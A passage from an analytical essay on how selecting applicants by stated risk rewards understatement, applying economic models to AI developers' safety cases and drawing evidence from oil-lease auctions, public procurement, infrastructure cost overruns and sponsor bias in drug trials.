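
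Two developers competing for a single permit come close to meeting this condition. If Harrow's model, Finch, fails to refuse requests it should refuse when a user writes in Welsh, Harrow's rival would gladly tell the regulator, who could check the claim in an afternoon, so Harrow would do well to admit the fault first.

However, the rival has to know about the fault. It can test a model that is already on sale, but safety cases often concern models that are not yet on sale, and Harrow keeps its internal tests and many of its safeguards confidential. Rivals also stay silent about faults they share. If every applicant relies on a public test that misses a dangerous skill, a developer that points this out damages its own safety case as much as the others'. No applicant wants the regulator to learn that all of them are riskier than they claim, so the condition fails in the case that matters most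 for public safety.

Consulting more experts may not help a regulator who cannot tell which of them are biased. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, a decision-maker pays to consult experts one after another. Some are unbiased, and others want the decision to go as far as possible in one direction. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones to discourage further consultation, and the decision-maker can end up worse off when more experts are available.

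### Everyone inflates and nobody is fooled

The regulator could also accept that every developer understates risk and correct for it. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, analysed company managers who want a high share price today and can raise current profits by quietly giving up good investments. Investors cannot see how much a particular manager has inflated profits, but they can work out how much a manager in that position would, and they subtract that amount. The managers still inflate profits, because investors would subtract the usual amount from the profits of anyone who stopped. Stein compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

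A regulator that knows every developer divides its risk estimate by ten can multiply by ten and recover the honest estimates. If a candid developer submitted 1 in 1,000, the regulator would read it as 1 in 100, so the developer has to understate its risk to be understood correctly. The regulator isn't misled, but developers spend effort on making risks look small when they could have spent it on reducing them.

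In Stein's model, managers inflate current profits more when they care more about the current share price and when investors give current profits more weight in their forecasts. By analogy, an AI developer would understate risk more when more depends on the approval and when the regulator relies more heavily on the developer's own figures. Investors can correct for the inflation only because they can predict its size, and a regulator of frontier AI has little history on which to base such a prediction.

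### When the regulator cannot tell who shades

Suppose half the developers understate their risk tenfold, the other half are candid, and their documents look alike. The average document then understates risk by a factor of about three (the geometric mean of one and ten). A regulator that multiplies every figure by three is right on average, but it overcorrects the candid developers and undercorrects the others.

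With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a candid developer whose true risk is 1 in 10,000 passes 84% of the time before the regulator corrects for understatement and 69% of the time afterwards. If it starts understating its risk too, its pass rate rises to 93%. A developer that understates a true risk of 1 in 316 passes 50% of the time despite the correction, compared with 31% when every developer is candid and the regulator makes no correction. Each candid developer that starts understating its risk increases the correction the regulator needs to make, which lowers the pass rates of those still candid. If all the others understate their risk and the regulator multiplies stated risks by ten, the last candid developer at 1 in 10,000 passes only half the time.

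Multiplying every developer's risk figure by the same correction factor does not change their ranking, so if only one of three developers understates its risk, it still wins 63% of the time.

Fischer and Verrecchia modelled uncertainty about motives in 2000, and Nguyen (2015) sets out their model in *Reporting Bias*. A manager privately observes earnings e and reports r = e + b, where b is the bias. The manager chooses b to maximise xP − cb²/2, where P is the share price, c is the cost of bias, and x is how strongly the manager wants to raise the price. Only the manager knows x. Investors set the price at P = βr + α, where α corrects for the average bias and β is the weight they give the report. The manager's best choice of bias is βx/c, and the weight satisfies

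β = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₙ² + (β/c)²σₓ²)

Here σᵥ² is the variance of the company's true value, σₙ² is the variance of the error in what the manager observes, and σₓ² measures investors' uncertainty about the manager's motive. If investors know the motive, the last term disappears and they can subtract the bias exactly, as in Stein's model. If they don't, their uncertainty acts like extra measurement error. With σᵥ² and σₙ² both set to 1, investors give the report a weight of 0.50 when they know the motive. If σₓ² is also 1, the weight falls to 0.45 when c is 1, and to 0.18 when c is 0.1 and the report is easier to bias.

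A regulator in the investors' position would be right to be sceptical, but it would learn less from every developer, including the candid ones. Learning about developers' motives would help, but *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains that investors who know more about managers' incentives react more strongly to managers' reports, which gives managers more reason to bias them.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can stop completely when buyers can judge only average quality. In its example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and three-quarters of p to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay p and no car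 sells at any price.

Candid developers are like the owners of good used cars, because the regulator treats them as average even though their safety work costs money and delays their products. They can start understating risk, cut the safety work that the regulator cannot see, or withdraw, whether by publishing less, leaving a voluntary scheme or launching in another country. Akerlof counts the losses from such withdrawal as a cost of dishonesty, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". Where approval is compulsory, full withdrawal seems less likely for AI developers than for used-car owners, since a developer with a valuable model has a lot to lose by leaving and would usually lose less by understating risk.

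### Misleading without a false sentence

A developer can also understate risk when every result it reports is accurate. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who wants a treatment approved and an evaluator who wants to make the right decision. The researcher can bias a trial by choosing where to run it, which subjects get the treatment, or which results to report. The evaluator expects this and allows for it.

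In their example of selective sampling, the researcher can run the trial in Milan or in Copenhagen. Harrow might similarly choose to test Finch's safeguards on its website or on the interface that programmers use. Suppose the safeguards have an even chance of working in each setting, independently of the other. A test scores one point if they work in the tested setting, plus one point for luck half the time. If Harrow picks the setting at random, a quarter of tests score two points. After such a score, the regulator knows that the safeguards work in one setting and gives even odds for the other, so it expects them to work in 75% of settings.

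Now suppose Harrow has privately learned whether the safeguards work in one of the two settings. If they do, it runs the official test there, and if they don't, it tests the other setting. Everything in its report is still true. Top scores become more common, occurring in three-eighths of tests, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards work because Harrow may have avoided a setting where it knew they would fail. A regulator that understands this expects the safeguards to work in only 67% of settings after a top score. If the regulator requires 60%, Harrow gains approval more often and the regulator makes worse decisions. If the regulator requires 70%, it never approves Finch, and both sides are worse off than with an honest test.

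Selection of this kind can also help a lenient regulator, one that rejects only on strongly unfavourable evidence, because a failure in the setting that Harrow chose is especially convincing bad news. In their simple model, Di Tillio and colleagues find that a demanding evaluator loses from selective sampling and selective reporting but gains when the researcher uses private knowledge to assign subjects to treatment.

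They also cite a real energy-saving programme, which a company tested in 111 randomised trials with American utilities. The first trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and the measured effect declined at later sites. Even with more than 8 million people in the trials, the effect on the general population was hard to estimate.

Real evaluators may not correct for manipulation as well as the model assumes. Degan, Li and Xie tested a simplified version of the model in a laboratory for a 2023 paper, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*. Participants playing the researcher behaved as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the theory. Being able to manipulate the sample always benefited the researcher in the experiment, although in theory it can sometimes leave the researcher worse off because the evaluator is sceptical.

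A developer can also run many tests and report only the best. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that this doesn't necessarily hurt an evaluator who knows about it. With normally distributed errors, the best of ten tests typically understates the risk by a factor of 35 (the same as with ten equal applicants), but a regulator that knows there were ten can correct for it. The remaining error is a factor of about four, compared with ten for a single test, because the best of ten results varies less than a single result. With exponentially distributed errors, where very favourable results are more common, the best result is less informative than a single random one, even after the correction.

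The regulator can correct the error reliably only if it knows how many tests Harrow ran. If it assumes one test when Harrow ran ten, it will correct none of the error, and if it assumes ten when Harrow ran one, it will typically overstate the risk by just as much. The 2021 paper applies the same mathematics to auctions and finds that, under some distributions of bidders' information, the winning bids reveal less about an item's value as more bidders join. A regulator with more applicants might likewise learn less from the winning figure.

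### Two models of competition between AI firms

Two economic models from 2026 directly address rivalry between AI developers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or test it privately first. A firm that releases first gains a larger market share and pays for only part of any harm. Competition can push both firms to release early even when they would earn more together by waiting. This becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. In some cases, each firm rushes only because it expects the other to. But when private testing is imprecise and the technologies are very similar, each firm may hold back to learn from the other's release.

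Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The University of Chicago reports in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that as more firms join, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed rather than safety, making disaster more likely. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be harmful overall, since a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, the others slow down too.

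The two models cover the timing and speed of development, not the honesty of safety reports, but they suggest why a developer might gain by understating risk. A large first-mover advantage makes early approval more valuable, which gives the developer more reason to report a low risk. A firm might also gain by pretending to commit to caution if its rivals cannot check.

Choi and colleagues describe a third model, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, that comes closer to the regulator's problem. In it, the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks of their systems, so a tax meant to make developers bear the social cost of their AI does not produce the best outcome. The three economists therefore propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

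### Predictions to test

Taken together, these arguments predict where selection should reward shading:

- Applicants should shade more when the prize is large compared with the penalty they expect.
- In a ranking, applicants throughout the field should shade. Under a fixed limit, those near the limit should shade most, and stated figures should cluster just on the passing side.
- Shading should be worse when the outcome is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to one applicant.
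- Applicants that choose their own tests should report better results than those that follow a required list, especially if nobody else knows how many tests they ran.
- A uniform correction should work tolerably well when everyone shades by a similar amount, and badly when some applicants are candid.
- Rivals should expose one another's faults when they can inspect the evidence, but keep quiet about faults they share.

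Records of the losing applicants can help distinguish shading from honest selection error. If estimates are honest and correct on average, their errors should balance out across the whole pool, whereas shading makes the losers' figures too low as well. Honest estimates also should not depend on the stakes, so if a firm states a lower risk for the same product when more money depends on a low figure, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

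## What do auctions and public procurement show?

Auctions of oil rights offer a good test of whether the most optimistic bidder wins, because drilling later shows roughly what each tract was worth. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, raised the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and their job was to prevent a repeat. They noted that the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 than it would have from a local credit union. They attributed this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the tract's value. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later article in the journal *Operations Research*, tested the idea in a formal model and found that it applied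 well beyond oil.

### Did oil companies correct for the curse?

The US government sold leases on blocks of seabed by sealed bid, and the highest bidder paid its bid in cash before drilling. Groups of about six companies often shared a seismic survey costing around $12 million, but they interpreted the same data very differently. The second-highest bid averaged 56% of the highest.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the government leased between 1954 and 1969. They estimated each tract's profit from production records and drilling costs. By these estimates, the companies would have earned an average of $3.76 million per bid, in 1972 dollars, if every bid had won at the price offered. They earned an average of $1.63 million per tract on those they actually won. Part of this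 gap arises because valuable tracts drew more bids and so count more often in the first figure, but most individual companies also earned less on average from the tracts they won than they would have from all those they bid for.

Texaco did worst, losing $374 million on 44 tracts. It would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on, so the winner's curse alone cannot explain its losses. Texaco had picked reasonable sites but consistently overvalued them. Other companies had estimated well but bid too much. With hindsight, Standard Oil of California would have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting all its bids by 70%, because it would have been outbid on many poor tracts and paid less for the good ones.

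On tracts in unexplored areas, profits fell as the number of bidders rose, and were negative with seven or more. Companies may have ignored the winner's curse, but even a careful bidder would have allowed too little for it on tracts that drew unusually many bidders, because companies did not know how many rivals would bid on a particular tract. Experience did not obviously help, since the heavily contested tracts did even worse in the later sales.

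Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, dealt with this problem by counting the large companies active around each tract. Companies could know that number in advance because they employed scouts to watch their rivals' survey boats. The study covered 1,260 tracts from 1954 to 1970. At each bid level, it compared the average value of all tracts that received such a bid with the average value of the tracts that such a bid won. The difference, which measures the winner's curse, averaged $2.73 million (in 1982 dollars) where six or fewer large companies were likely to bid and $6.13 million where more than six were.

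Most of the large companies, again except Texaco, allowed for the difference. On the more contested tracts, they bid only about a third of the average value of tracts won at that price. Profits were about the same whether many or few rivals were likely, and the data were inconsistent with a model in which companies ignore what winning implies. The correction was imperfect, because companies seem to have overestimated the value of the less contested tracts.

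The average tract brought in $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties, against a winning bid of $6.2 million. This was better than the Arco engineers described. However, Hendricks and colleagues counted production up to 1991 and left out the costs of surveys and bid preparation. The industry as a whole seems to have made money in these sales, although the winning estimates were too high.

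The companies also differed in what they knew. Some tracts lay next to existing discoveries, and the owner of a neighbouring lease knew far more about them than an outsider did. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that neighbours kept 42% of the value of the tracts they won, while outsiders kept 6% and on average earned nothing after paying their bids. Outsiders lost money on the tracts that drew only one or two bids, where the neighbour had often stayed away or bid low. An AI developer could make the same mistake by offering a model for a use that a rival with better test results had quietly decided to avoid.

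The winner's curse arises only if bidders are estimating one shared value. Some economists have questioned whether the companies were doing so, since a tract might be worth more to one company than to another. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry* (Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna, 2018) tested this on sales from 1954 to 1983 and found evidence of a shared value, but only after allowing for differences between tracts that bidders could see and researchers could not.

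### Do more rivals make the winner more optimistic?

As the number of bidders grows, the lowest estimate tends to fall further below the true cost, but bidders can keep the winning bid from falling with it by adding a margin. Suppose that a bridge would cost any of several builders $10 million, and that their honest estimates have a standard deviation of $2 million. The lowest estimate averages about $8.3 million with three builders, $7.5 million with six, and $6.9 million with ten. To break even on average, a builder that expects to win only when its estimate is the lowest must add $1.7 million to that estimate against two rivals and $3.1 million against nine.

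More rivals also force each builder to accept a thinner profit margin, so the two effects work in opposite directions, as Thaler points out. Which is stronger depends on how uncertain the cost is and how well bidders understand the problem.

In some road-building auctions, caution about the winner's curse outweighs the pressure to bid low. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, fitted a model to bids for construction contracts in New Jersey and found that, for a large subset, the typical price rose as competition increased. An earlier version, Hong and Shum (2001), put the rise at about 15% when the number of bidders went from three to six. De Silva and Rosa (2025), in *Winner's Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement*, found a smaller effect in Oklahoma. They studied bridge contracts from the late 1990s, for which builders could not be sure of the soil or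 the state of the old structure until work began. They estimated that winning bids would have been 4.4% lower without the curse, and that the state could have saved 3.4% by limiting each auction to three bidders. These figures come from simulations of bidders who reason correctly about the curse, so they show what caution would cost in such a market but don't independently prove that every builder was cautious.

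Toll roads provide a more direct measure of optimism, because companies bidding to run one have to forecast its traffic. *The more the merrier?* (Athias and Nuñez, 2008) compares the winning forecasts for 49 toll-road concessions around the world with the traffic that later used the roads. The winners' forecasts were less inflated when more companies were bidding. The effect was stronger where the government had not published its own forecast, which fits the theory, since bidders then faced more uncertainty. Athias and Nuñez conclude that more competition can be good for toll roads, because it offsets a general tendency to overestimate traffic. However, their sample is small, and they had to use traffic forecasts as a proxy for the bids.

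Software companies seem to behave differently. Jørgensen reports in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* that managers facing many rivals commonly said they would bid as usual or lower. A more cautious bid is less likely to win, which makes writing a proposal hardly worthwhile.

Jørgensen also describes a field study in which researchers invited 35 companies to bid a fixed price for the same piece of software and hired four of them to build it. They chose one mainly for its low price, two for a mix of price and competence, and one mainly for competence. The company chosen for competence had bid more than seven times as much as the one chosen for price. Its costs exceeded its estimate by 15%, while the other three overran by 130% to 174%. The cheapest company also delivered the worst software, and the lower a company's bid was, the more effort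 the client had to spend supporting and supervising it.

This was one project with four builders, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Optimism also does not fully explain the low price. If the companies' estimates were in proportion to their bids, the lowest bidder spent only about a third as much as the most competent company, even after its overrun. The wider pool of bids is more informative. Companies with relevant experience bid 60% more on average than those without it, and companies that had helped specify the software bid 70% more than those that joined later. Jørgensen attributes much of this to differences in understanding, because people who know less about a problem tend to overlook more of the work. A client that cannot judge competence may then take the cheapest offer as a sign of efficiency when it comes from the company that understands the job least.

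The same could happen with safety cases. A developer that has spent years studying how its models fail will probably list more failure modes, and may state a higher risk, than a newcomer that has looked for fewer. If a buyer ranks the two on stated risk, the more knowledgeable developer is at a disadvantage. Jørgensen advises picking two or three suppliers on competence alone and only then asking them for prices.

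### Who pays when the winner is wrong?

An oil company that overbid lost its own money and found out fairly soon. It had five years to explore a lease, and about half of the tracts that companies drilled were productive, so a company that had won a hundred tracts had plenty of evidence about its own estimates. Bidders therefore had a reason to be cautious and a way to learn how cautious to be.

Athias and Nuñez found that bidders for toll-road contracts were less cautious in countries with weaker institutions, where a winner could more easily renegotiate the contract later. If a company expects the government to raise the toll or extend the contract when traffic is lower than forecast, it has less to lose from an inflated forecast, and that forecast helps it win.

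A bidder can also pass its losses to investors. *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, examines overbidding for toll roads, including in Australia, where governments have refused to renegotiate. It lists causes including bidding groups led by firms with short-term aims, large success fees for the consultants who forecast the traffic, the sale of shares to less sophisticated investors, and a lack of rigorous independent checks on forecasts. Under these arrangements, the people who produced or benefited from an optimistic forecast could collect their money before the actual traffic was known.

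An AI developer is in a similar position if most of the harm from its system would fall on others. Suppose approval is worth $50 million to a developer, and an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. The developer believes the risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000, but it is really 1 in 100. At the true risk, the expected harm is $100 million, twice what the approval is worth, so the system should not go ahead. But the developer's own expected loss at that risk is only $10 million, so it would still profit from approval, and learning about the winner's curse would not change its decision.

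A developer also has less opportunity to be cautious than the oil companies had. An oil company can leave its geologists' estimate unchanged and bid less to avoid overpaying. In a contest between safety cases, the stated risk is both the estimate and the bid. To correct for the winner's curse, a developer would have to publish a higher risk than its staff believe, and it would lose approvals by doing so while the public received most of the benefit.

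The developer bears some losses itself, such as lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. These losses should make the developer more careful about frequent and visible failures than about rare catastrophes.

### Are low cost estimates mistakes or lies?

Large public works often cost more than planners forecast, and researchers have argued about why for two decades. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has led much of this work, blames psychological optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) argues that such biases are the root cause and rejects explanations based on project complexity or scope changes.

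Flyvbjerg and colleagues were replying to Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had called some of Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". Much of the dispute is about which earlier figure to measure a cost overrun from. Suppose planners announce a railway at $100 million, a government approves it at $130 million, a builder signs a contract for $150 million, and the final cost is $160 million. The overrun is 60% from the announcement, 23% from the approval and 7% from the contract. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the contract price, and they stress that planners often change a project deliberately during design, so the finished railway may differ from the one first estimated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the decision-makers had accurate figures.

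The two sides also disagree about the data. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues accept that his original sample of 258 transport projects probably did not represent all such projects. They think it understates the problem, since managers of the worst projects have the most reason to withhold their records. Outsiders cannot easily check the data because those who supply it often insist on confidentiality.

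Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that selection alone can produce cost overruns, so an overrun does not prove that anyone lied. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) used better data to follow 292 road and rail investments through Sweden's national plans from 2010 to 2022. Costs rose by 28% on average for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but by only about 7% from the final go-ahead to completion.

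A minority of projects caused most of the increase during planning, while the most common change was close to zero. This is some evidence that promoters do not all understate their estimates by a similar amount, because that would have moved the whole distribution upwards. The pattern fits better with a few very large errors or lies. Eliasson's data cannot fully separate errors from lies, because a project enters the records only once the government has put it in the plan, and a low estimate may have helped it get there.

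Eliasson's own explanation is early lock-in. Swedish projects must pass three government decisions before construction, and in principle the government can cancel a project at any of them. In practice, a new plan usually drops only a few projects, and often none, even when costs have risen sharply. The early estimate therefore determines what gets built, before anyone has surveyed the ground or settled the design. Planners then have little reason to look for cheaper designs. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can demand expensive extras, because they know the state will not cancel it. Lock-in also rewards the misrepresentation that Flyvbjerg describes, because anyone who wants a road has a strong reason to understate its cost early on.

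*Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, an Oxford study by Chapman, covers 228 Swedish road projects from 1998 to 2022 and 96 rail projects from 2005 to 2022. The median road project cost 2.7% more than planned and the median rail project 1.8% less. Chapman argues that these results cast doubt on the claim that optimism and misrepresentation are endemic. But the study compares costs with the plan at the final decision to build, after most of the increases that Eliasson found. Because the figures are medians, a small number of disastrous projects would hardly affect them. Sweden also has little corruption and a capable transport agency, and other countries have done much worse. Eliasson cites average overruns ranging from 8% for Norwegian roads to 135% for roads funded by American development aid.

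Together, the Swedish studies suggest that late estimates can be accurate even when early ones are much too low, so it matters when the real decision is made. A safety case that a developer writes just before release is like a late estimate. By then the company may have spent billions on training the model and promised it to customers, and an accurate safety case will not help much if nobody is prepared to act on bad news. Judgements made before training are more likely to decide what gets built, but they rest on weaker evidence.

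It may not matter much to a buyer whether a low estimate began as a mistake or a lie. Adding a standard percentage to every estimate, the idea behind reference class forecasting, can correct the average in either case. Eliasson objects that the choice of projects remains distorted, because the few projects that will overrun badly get the same percentage as the rest. Outside review of each estimate can do better. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns in Norway fell sharply after the government introduced external checks on initial estimates.

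### Can a buyer refuse the lowest bid?

A simple way to stop rewarding the most optimistic bidder is not to choose the lowest bid. In an average-bid auction, the bid closest to an average of all the bids wins. Italy used a version of this for most public works around 2000. Officials set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the bids, averaged the rest, and used a second calculation to set the price below which a bid could not win.

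The rule protects the buyer from a builder that has badly underestimated the cost, but it also removes builders' reason to bid their own costs. Each builder instead tries to guess what the others will bid, so an efficient builder gains nothing from its lower costs and the winner is more or less random.

It also invites collusion, because a group that submits several bids can move the average. Suppose ten independent builders bid €91,000, €92,000 and so on up to €100,000. The average is €95,500, and a builder at €95,000 or €96,000 wins. Then five colluding companies join. Four bid €110,000, which raises the average to about €99,600, and the fifth bids exactly that and wins. This example leaves out the trimming of extreme bids, which would require a group to have more members. Prosecutors in Turin uncovered groups of construction companies that had coordinated their bids in this way, and a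 court convicted many of the participants.

Turin had by then gone back to awarding contracts to the lowest bidder, and other Italian authorities later did the same. The economist Francesco Decarolis used these changes to compare the two systems. Prices fell after the switch, but cost overruns and delays increased. A builder that could renegotiate or walk away at little cost had less reason to make sure it could do the job for the price it had offered. Buyers therefore had to screen low bids before awarding a contract, checking whether the builder could do the work. Screening can remove some of the bids most likely to fail, but it takes expert staff and delays the work.

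European Union law requires public buyers to screen for abnormally low bids. The buyer must ask any bidder whose price looks abnormally low to explain it, and may reject the bid if the explanation, such as a cheaper construction method or unusually good terms from a supplier, does not account for the price. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that a buyer could not reject such bids by formula without giving the bidder a chance to explain, since a low price may come from a better method. Jørgensen similarly recommends that software clients compare each bid with the average of all the bids or with their own independent estimate, and avoid very low bids that come without a convincing reason. He warns that an independent estimate that is too optimistic may be worse than none.

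A regulator could treat an unusually low stated risk in the same way. Suppose, in the earlier example of three equally risky developers, the regulator questions any developer whose figure is more than ten times lower than the geometric mean of its two rivals' figures. If one developer states a tenth of its honest estimate and the others are honest, the regulator questions it half the time. But when all three are honest, the regulator still questions each of them 21% of the time. It would also question an honest developer whose system was ten times safer just as often as the one that understated its risk. If all three understate their risk by the same factor, the regulator questions them no more often than if all were honest.

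A regulator can therefore use the comparison to decide which safety case to examine first, but not whether to reject it. That decision depends on whether the developer can point to something checkable, such as a safeguard its rivals lack, and whether the regulator has staff who can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

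## What does drug approval show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the expert staff to question flattering claims, and it uses threshold approval. Before selling a new medicine, a company must show that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. Approved medicines for the same illness then compete for prescriptions. Researchers can therefore compare what companies tell the FDA, which checks their data, with what they tell doctors, who usually can't check it.

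Most of this research concerns overstated benefits, not understated risks, but a company gains from a flattering estimate in both cases.

### How the FDA judges a medicine

*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out the legal standard for approval. A company needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. These are trials that can separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. They normally have a clear protocol, a suitable control group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments and a reliable measure of patients' response.

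Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In phase I they check its safety in a small group, in phase II they look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and in phase III they test whether it works in a larger group of patients.

Before a trial starts, the company sends the FDA a protocol that names the main outcome, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks, and the method of analysis. If the company chose the outcome after seeing the results, it could pick the one that looked best by chance. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a single test. With twenty independent outcomes, it would have about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

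A company applying for approval must report all its phase II and phase III trials, including the failures. It normally submits the data on individual patients, and FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses. They sometimes reach a different conclusion from the company's.

### Where drugs are compared with one another

Some companies test a new drug against an existing treatment to show that it is not much worse, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In these non-inferiority trials, the company sets a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable loss of benefit. Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients, 60% would recover without treatment, and the margin is 10 percentage points. In a large enough trial, a new antibiotic that cures 72% could pass. If another company then tested its antibiotic against that one, it could pass with a cure rate of 64%, only 4 percentage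 points better than no treatment.

Statisticians call this drift biocreep, and regulators guard against it by requiring a comparator whose own benefit is well established. The European AI code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model could produce the same drift if developers could use each newly exempted model as the next reference.

Non-inferiority trials can also reward carelessness. If many patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look alike and the new one is more likely to pass.

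Comparison matters most after approval, when doctors choose among approved drugs and insurers decide which to cover. Oostrom (2024) reports in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* that companies keep running trials at this stage, partly to set their drugs apart from rivals. Merck, for example, ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen. Merck's chief scientist described the trial as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

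### Each company's drug tends to win

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. Drug companies had paid for 33 of them, and in 90% of those the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid.

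Heres and colleagues found possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording. A company can give the rival drug at a dose too low to work well, or high enough to cause side effects. It can also emphasise its best results. In one trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker, the drug did not differ from risperidone on 21 of 25 measures of effectiveness, yet the abstract stressed olanzapine's superiority.

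These trials weaken the hope that rivals will expose one another's faults. The companies had full access to their competitors' products and a strong reason to find weaknesses, but a regulator would have had to discount their findings as well. Oostrom also describes how Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and reported that it did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were too severely ill for a remedy that even its supporters recommended only for milder cases.

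The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Pink Sheet's *Antipsychotic Trials Biased Towards Sponsor’s Drug, Study Suggests* also covers an analysis by Lisa Bero and colleagues of 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Head-to-head trials were 20 times more likely to favour the sponsor's drug than the comparator. This is a ratio of odds, so it would turn an even chance into about 95%. Cholesterol is measured in a laboratory, which leaves less room for judgement than a psychiatrist's rating of a patient.

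In 2017, Lundh and colleagues published the broadest review comparing company-funded studies with others, for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covered 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies reported favourable results 27% more often and drew favourable conclusions 34% more often. They did no worse on standard checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, so a reviewer who looked only at those checks would have missed the difference.

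The figures are higher still among the most cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. But doctors probably cite successful trials more often, so the most cited trials would include many successes even if no company distorted anything.

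### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders. This rules out the explanation that a drug company wins most of its trials because it funds tests of only its best drugs. After introducing the antidepressant Effexor, Wyeth alone funded fourteen trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

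Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

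The effect was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, in comparisons where companies had funded all the trials. When two rivals each fund a trial of the same pair of drugs, the difference between their results includes both companies' distortions, so the larger effect doesn't show that rivalry made each company less honest.

The effect also tended to be larger for widely prescribed drugs and for drugs among the first of their kind. This fits the prediction that applicants exaggerate more when they have more to gain. For prescriptions, though, cause and effect could run the other way, since flattering trial results also help sell a drug.

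Oostrom attributes most of the effect to which trials were published. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their drug did well, while the results of drugs without a sponsor made little difference to publication. When Oostrom added the unpublished trials that researchers had found, the effect shrank by 20%. If each trial in the data represented four that had taken place, publication could explain about 90% of the effect. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the trials still missing resemble the unpublished ones that were found.

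Trial design seems to have mattered less than Heres and colleagues suspected. Among trials comparing the same two drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients. The measured differences explained about 4% of the effect of sponsorship, though the margin of error extended to almost half. Companies may also have chosen patients or methods in ways that the data don't record. Oostrom also found that companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors, and comparing trials of the same two drugs leaves out the effect of that choice.

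Doctors partly correct for sponsorship. Oostrom cites an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in which doctors read invented trial reports with randomly assigned funders. They were less willing to act on company-funded trials, even when the trials were rigorous. A candid company is therefore trusted less because of other companies' reputation, as it would be under a regulator that applied the same correction to every company.

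### What the regulator saw and what journals printed

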